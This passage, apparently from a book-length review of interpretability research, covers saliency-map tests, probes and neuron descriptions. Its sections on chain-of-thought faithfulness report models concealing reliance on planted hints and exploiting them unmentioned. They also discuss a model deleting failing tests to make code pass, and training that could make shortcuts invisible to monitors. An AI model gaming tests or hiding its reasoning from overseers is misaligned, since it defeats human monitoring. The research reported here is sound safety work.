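Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed a region of cases from the training data and tested on that region, as if a lender had expanded to customers unlike its old ones. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a strong tree-based method. They had started with 40 datasets and left out those where both methods failed or both did very well, so the result applies to a selected group.

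This model has a term for every pair of inputs, so with the 23 inputs of the credit challenge, a reader would have to study 23 curves and 253 surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even the shapes EBM learns are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricts the term for each pair to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

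Another approach is to make part of a pre-trained model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model matched existing pre-trained models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but an ordinary neural network still determines which borrowers are similar, and the weights don't show why.

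### Images and language

Rudin's argument about noise doesn't apply to most image recognition. If a photograph contains a chair, the right answer is always "chair", so a model that misses some chairs is worse. Individual pixels have no plain meaning that a short rule could use. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage here, and suggests building readable parts into them. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

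Grote calls this moderate interpretability. Regressions and decision trees have the strong kind, but Grote doubts that such models can match deep networks at reading medical images. In one study that Grote discusses, a network compared breast lesions with stored examples that radiologists had helped to mark. It scored about 0.84 on the same ranking measure as above, while radiologists scored 0.91. Grote treats the claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy as an empirical one, which a new kind of model could refute for any given task. In medicine, Grote would still give up some accuracy for a model that behaves consistently across hospitals.

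No readable model comes close to a large network on open-ended language. Rudin classes language with images as a problem without noise, but that doesn't seem quite right, because most sentences could continue in many ways. If noise were enough for a simple model to match a complex one, a short set of rules should predict the next word nearly as well as a large network. Nobody has found such rules, probably because language doesn't meet the other condition, that a simple function can approximate what the network computes.

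## Tests of whether explanations match the model

For images and open-ended language, the most accurate models are usually ones people can't read, so their outputs have to be explained afterwards. The *faithfulness* of such an explanation is how well it matches what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can look sensible, and nobody can check it against the true one, because anyone who had the true explanation would use it instead. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by damaging a model to see whether the explanation changes, planting a flaw to see whether the explanation reveals it, or comparing the results of several methods.

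### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an image classifier's output. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that reflected what the trained network had learned should change a great deal.

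Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would move the output, did change, and so did maps from GradCAM. Adebayo and colleagues compared the first two methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird" because a person would look at the bird too.

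In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some methods gave a mixed result. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Here is an invented image of four pixels, with a linear model whose gradients are just its weights:

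| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Trained weight × brightness | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Scrambled weight | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Scrambled weight × brightness | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Both maps are blank where the image is dark and coloured where it is bright, so both seem to pick out the object. Only the sign of pixel 3 shows the scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues found the same in real networks. After they scrambled the top layers, the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to about zero, but a viewer could still make out the bird.

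A method that gives the same picture for a working network and a randomized one can't help an engineer find a network's faults. But whether a method passes this test depends on the images. If each image contains one object on a plain background, there is little else for a map to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test: it highlighted the right object for the working network and gave a visibly different map for a randomized one.

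The test can detect an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation describes the model correctly. A program that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass easily, because changing the weights would change the dots.

### Planting a flaw

If researchers build a flaw into a model, they know at least part of the true explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. They pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag as a shortcut.

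To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers pasted the tag onto X-rays that the network had put in other age groups. They called the network flawed if more than 85% of these switched to "pre-puberty", and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Of the methods in the table, SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

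| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal networks, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (top row), but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients highlighted the tag more for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). An inspector who sees a bright tag on the map therefore can't conclude that the network uses it.

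The bottom row represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and looks at X-rays without one. Guided Backpropagation gives this inspector almost the same map for both networks. The other three methods give noticeably different maps, but a real inspector has only one network and can't make that comparison. When the planted flaw was a blurred background instead of a tag, every attribution method performed poorly, even on images that contained the blur.

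Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these explanations can confirm a visible flaw the user already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both could be right, because the maps of flawed and normal networks may differ in ways that don't show a person what the flaw is.

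A better option for someone who already suspects the tag is to paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the answers change. The researchers established the flaw this way.

### Comparing methods with one another

Two methods may explain the same output differently, but this doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists how often they saw such disagreements. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

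Disagreement can arise even when nothing is wrong. Take the lender's five-input linear model from earlier, and the applicant with 4,000 saved, three years in a job, one repaid loan, one missed payment and 1,000 owed:

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands saved | +2 | +8 |
| Years in job | +3 | +9 |
| Loans repaid | +5 | +5 |
| Payments missed | −6 | −6 |
| Thousands owed | −4 | −4 |

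The gradient is largest in absolute value for missed payments and repaid loans, while the product of gradient and input is largest for years in the job and savings. Both columns are correct because they measure different things. The gradient is the effect on the score of one more unit of an input, and the product is how much the input added to this applicant's score compared with having none of it.

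Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways, including the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common (*feature agreement*) and the share that they also rank in the same position (*rank agreement*). They applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little when comparing the top five of seven inputs, because any two such lists must share at least three. On news articles, where the inputs are words, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that score whole segments of a picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

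Agreement between explanation methods isn't strong evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input consistently agreed on the COMPAS data, but for a linear model with a baseline of zero the two formulas are identical, so a user who runs both gets the same calculation twice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This might spare users some confusion, but agreement that a model was trained to produce is very weak evidence that the explanations are true.

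Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Asking what each method measures would be more useful. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs something like the gradient, or a direct test of the change, and can ignore the other explanation.

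### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. It seemed to show brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass by chance.

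*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It collects reports that feature attribution, circuit searches, causal abstraction and other methods have produced plausible findings in networks with random weights. Since these networks have learned nothing, the findings cannot describe anything they learned to do.

The paper's own experiments concern *probes*, small models that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. If a probe is accurate, researchers often conclude that the network represents that information. They usually compare the probe's accuracy with random guessing, but the paper proposes comparing the trained network with copies that have random weights.

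The calculation is simple. Suppose researchers make 100 random copies and find that *k* of them give a probe at least as accurate as the trained network does. The *p*-value, the standard measure of how surprising the result would be if training had made no difference, is

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

If none of the copies does as well, p is about 0.01. If ten do, p is about 0.11, and most researchers wouldn't count that as a finding.

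On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on untrained copies of BERT with random weights. An untrained network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn on its own which numbers go with "awful" and which with "wonderful".

Some results hold up in this comparison. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, still do better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though the margin is much smaller than their margin over guessing. Another experiment repeated a well-known test of whether language models contain a map of the world, in which a probe predicts the coordinates of places from activations. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location and 1 is perfect, the probe scored about 0.45 on the numbers the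 model assigns to place names before its layers process them. Passing these numbers through random layers reduced the score to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained network does seem to add some geographic information, but most of what the probe found was there before the first layer. These models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments don't establish how many findings about today's largest models would weaken in the same way.

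*The Dead Salmons* itself calls this comparison a low bar. A probe can beat every random copy and still detect something that the network stores but never uses. The comparison also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well, such as the two circuits in the earlier lending network, each of which included only one of the duplicate savings neurons.

The paper analyses a similar case and finds that a richer test can help. Applied to the lending network, the test would force one of the savings neurons to be active for an applicant who has nothing, and the network would then lend. A circuit that leaves out this neuron predicts a refusal, so it fails the test. Forcing the other neuron rules out the other circuit in the same way. Only an explanation that includes both savings neurons passes. But in a large network, researchers wouldn't know in advance which neurons to force.

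### A language model's account of itself

Many language models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation of the answer. Unlike the lender's letter, it can also be part of the computation, because the model takes in the words it has already written as it produces the next ones.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is part of its computation by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the steps that were removed or altered. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in early tests of this kind on Claude models, the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

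The *hint test* plants a cause, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, say C. The hint might state that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C, and assume that the hint caused the switch.
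4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

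Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and had little relation to the models' size.

Young tried two ways of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The second searched for key phrases, such as "the professor believes", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

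| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

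The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the model then gives another reason for its choice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, 74.8% in Young's with Claude as the judge, and 94.8% in Young's with the phrase search. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard of acknowledgment. A single percentage for the honesty of a model's reasoning therefore means little unless the hints and scoring method are also given.

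People who see only the final answer learn less about how the model reached it. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, which is possible, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without them, using pairs of questions that can't have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments couldn't be the real reason for its answer. The study put the rate of unfaithful reasoning at 13% for GPT-4o-mini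 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model failed to mention three-quarters of Anthropic's hints. The two results are compatible because the hint figure counts omissions only where a hint had changed the answer, while the 0.04% counts contradictions among ordinary questions.

A model that passes the hint test has mentioned one cause that the researchers knew about, but the rest of its reasoning could still be wrong or leave out other influences.

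### When training changes what a model writes

Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that even an incomplete chain of thought can help people monitor a model. If a model writes that it will delete failing tests so that a program passes, a person or another model can read this and stop it. Developers might be tempted to penalise such statements in training.

If training penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The penalty favours both equally, so a model that writes about fewer shortcuts may still be taking as many as before. This problem did not arise with the lender's network from earlier sections, because nobody trained it on the letters that explained its decisions.

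Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a model when developers haven't trained the model to make that reasoning look good. But avoiding such training may not be enough. Anthropic's models that learned to exploit hints hardly ever mentioned them, and Young takes this as a sign that rewarding a model only for its results can also make its written reasoning differ from what it does.

If a model's chain of thought doesn't mention shortcuts, the model may have taken none, or it may have taken some and left them out. To tell which, testers have to detect shortcuts some other way, for example by checking the model's actions or by planting shortcuts they can recognise.

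## Experiments in which people try to understand a model

Even a faithful explanation is useless to someone who can't follow it, so researchers also test explanations on people. The usual measure is how much better people predict the model with an explanation than without one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this *explanation utility*:

Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

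Suppose people predict a loan model's decisions correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 72% of the time with them. The explanation utility is the difference, 12 percentage points. If each figure comes from only 100 predictions, the difference could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 13 points. With 1,000 predictions each, the margin is about 4 points.

People's predictions of a model's decisions have to be tested on new cases, because an explanation can reveal the decision it explains. A letter containing the words "refused for lack of a steady job" is useful in such a test only if it helps a reader predict the decision on the next applicant. The gain in accuracy from an explanation also depends on how hard the task is. People who are right 95% of the time without an explanation can gain at most 5 percentage points.

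Barez and colleagues define *debugging utility* as the increase in the chance that people fix a model's error. They warn that an explanation may be clear to a specialist in one field but not to a specialist in another.

### Working through a model by hand

Lipton's simulatability requires that a person can work out a model's output step by step. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online to try this. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a real effort.

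Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models had two to five inputs, labelled only with letters so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, the page set out every multiplication and addition, with blanks to fill in. After giving the model's yes-or-no answer, participants saw the same case with one input slightly changed and had to give the model's new answer. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks to fill in.

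| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would score 50% in each of the first two columns and about 25% in the last. The 54% for the network is statistically no better than guessing. The results support the common belief that people find trees and linear models easier to follow than networks.

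Over a third of the participants got the first answer wrong with logistic regression, even though a regression with at most five inputs needs only a few multiplications. The lender's five-input linear model counted as simulatable earlier because a person could finish the arithmetic in under a minute, but that assumed the person would make no mistakes. Slack and colleagues' regression was also harder than the lender's model, because it had decimal weights and the final step required an exponential. Anyone who understood the formula could have skipped that step, because the answer is "yes" whenever the total before it is above zero.

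Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, though the trend in mistakes was clear only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one network. No tree or regression in the experiment needed that many, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something about networks.

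### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose nearly all the apartments so that both versions predicted the same price, and any difference in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model.

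The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. A lender that published a formula with eight inputs might therefore make its decisions harder for the public to predict, unless people had more time or a calculator.

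The researchers used the last apartment to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars and the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

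This is probably because people who were busy with the weights didn't notice the apartment's unusual layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing it out, and for them the difference almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. A lender could easily do the same by having staff record their own view of an application before they see the score.

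Seeing the model's weights didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments either. In the first experiment, people's confidence in the visible two-input model was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than in the hidden eight-input one, but their own estimates were just as far from each model's predictions in both cases. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

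### Data scientists and the tools made for them

These participants were laypeople, and specialists might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use tools designed to help them understand models. Six used an additive model with charts of each input's effect, and five used SHAP, the software for Shapley values, on a model made of many decision trees.

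The researchers had first interviewed other data scientists about common problems, then built six of these into a task based on 1994 census records. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might carelessly do to fill in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38.

Ten of the 11 participants recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. Only four questioned the spike at 38. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

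Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. About two-thirds rated the model as ready to use. Some participants in the first study had trusted the tools simply because they were popular.

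People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and found the task less demanding. This fits Rudin's argument for readable models, although even the additive model's users seldom questioned what they saw.

Everyone in these two studies had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, and spent about a fifth as long on the task. The paper proposes that this happens because of *bounded rationality*, which means that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If that is right, the charts may do harm even when they are accurate, because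 people stop looking too soon.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart of Shapley values. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations helped 28 volunteers predict the answers of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

The two-round procedure came partly from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which compared explanation methods by how well they helped people predict a model's outputs. In the first round, participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation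 of its first answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Follow-up adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Follow-up changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanation utility was therefore 2 percentage points, or about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700. When the follow-up changed an assumption, people were right less than half the time in both rounds. Their confidence rose by more than one point.

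Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people predict the model. The human results are weak evidence for this, because a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Participants were also considering each follow-up for the second time, and no group got a second look without an explanation, so the second look itself could account for some of the gain and some of the extra confidence.

The participants' comments show why the gain was so uneven. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up, but could mislead when they included a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

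These results are consistent with Kaur and colleagues' finding that people can feel they understand a model without understanding it well. They don't test the finding that seeing a model's workings can make its mistakes harder to notice, because nobody in the experiment had to catch one. Newer models' explanations may be more informative than GPT-4's, or only more persuasive.

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, many researchers now use another language model in place of the participants. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't exact, since the language models also judged explanations written by two models other than GPT-4. But even on the questions that people answered, the human and machine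 predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Other work from 2026 shows how differently such stand-ins can behave from people:

- *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as a stand-in can bypass the explanation. It might simply answer the question itself, for example, and be right whenever the two models agree.
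- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a stand-in with the same architecture as the model it has to predict, which is an advantage no human reader has.
- In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a plain template that quoted the most influential sentence helped a language model's predictions substantially more than smoother prose did. Human readers might also do better with the plain version, but that needs an experiment with people.

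### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People may also learn to predict a model from examples, without an explanation in words. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

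AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. They looked for weights on the neurons in one layer that made the weighted sum of activations higher throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They called each set of weights a concept, and favoured sets with mostly zero weights.

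Suppose three neurons have activations of 4, 1 and 2 in the chosen continuation, and 1, 3 and 2 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give weighted sums of 4 and 1, so the first neuron is enough to separate the two. Schut and colleagues compared whole sequences of positions, and one of the layers they searched had 16,384 neurons.

Many of the concepts found this way were familiar, or applied to only one position. The researchers kept those that passed two tests:

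1. **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished version's move in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on positions that shared a concept helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new to people?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept's weights more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

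Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
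| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on another square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two after studying AlphaZero's play.

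It is hard to tell how much the grandmasters understood. They may have learned the specific concepts, or they may only have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, although they point out that players at this level look for unobvious moves all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question, but the study included such a comparison only for the computer student. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because so few people took part.

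A player can also match AlphaZero's move without knowing how its network found it, because strong players can sometimes find the best move on their own. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed some of the plans. But Schut and colleagues could describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only tentatively, and said it wasn't clear exactly what the concept's examples had in common.

A grandmaster who can't put an idea into words can still win games with it, but being unable to explain an idea would matter more outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an article which points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to colleagues.

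### What laboratory tasks leave out

Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model shouldn't be called interpretable unless people can work out its answer and say how a small change to the input would affect it. Their example is a defence lawyer who wants to check that software calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how slightly different facts would have changed it.

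But failure in the experiment is weaker evidence about professionals than it seems. A lawyer with a client to defend would probably take more care than an online participant who is paid $3.50 regardless of their answers. The lawyer could also use a computer for the arithmetic and concentrate on checking the inputs.

Removing the meaning of the inputs made the models easier to compare, but it also removed one of the main ways people catch errors. A doctor has reason to doubt a model in which asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but can't use medical knowledge to judge a weight on "input a". Most of Kaur and colleagues' participants accepted the spike at age 38 even though their inputs had meaning, so people don't always use their knowledge of a subject to check a model.

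Most of these experiments also lasted a single session. A loan officer who uses the same model for a year may gradually learn which applicants it misjudges, or may stop checking its predictions. An hour-long experiment can't show which happens.

Experiments on language models use even narrower tasks. Hong and Roth's participants predicted one yes-or-no answer at a time, but people now give these models long assignments involving many actions. Someone who can predict whether a model will say that a cheetah could outrun a sports car may be unable to predict whether it will delete a failing test to make a program pass.

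## Experiments that read the parts of a neural network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a network by the computations of its internal parts, such as its hidden neurons. Most people in the earlier experiments instead judged a model from its inputs, outputs, weights or written reasons. Researchers who study networks this way have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every neuron at once, switch any of them off and run exactly the same input again.

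### How to describe a neuron

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. One part of a layer, called *attention*, brings in information from earlier positions. The other part is a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its *activation*, from the list, multiplies a fixed set of output weights by it, and adds the results to the numbers in the list. A neuron *fires* when its activation is far from zero. Researchers can study both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds when it does, such as values that make words beginning with a vowel more likely.

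An experiment on one neuron usually has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Describe what those passages have in common. Language models now write most of these descriptions.
3. Give the description to a person or model that hasn't seen the activations, and ask for a prediction of the activations on new text.
4. Switch the neuron off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and see how the output changes.

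Suppose the description in step 2 is "the sinking of the Titanic". These activations are invented:

| Token | The | Titanic | hit | an | iceberg | and | sank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the description | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Actual | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.86, so the description is good, though whoever made the predictions didn't expect "iceberg" to count. Step 4 is still necessary, because a neuron can fire on a topic without affecting what the model writes about it.

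Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected neurons by hand in the mid-2010s found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Attempts to describe neurons in bulk went badly. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project used a language model to write and test descriptions of neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives both figures. Its author, Cammarata, started the OpenAI project and now takes a much more hopeful view.

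### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example in an image-recognition network responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The description "cats or cars" is awkward but usable, whereas a list of thirty unrelated things would hardly count as a description.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Here is one way to fit five concepts into two neurons, whose activations can be negative, as they can in many language models:

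| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Contract | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tuesday | −0.81 | −0.59 |
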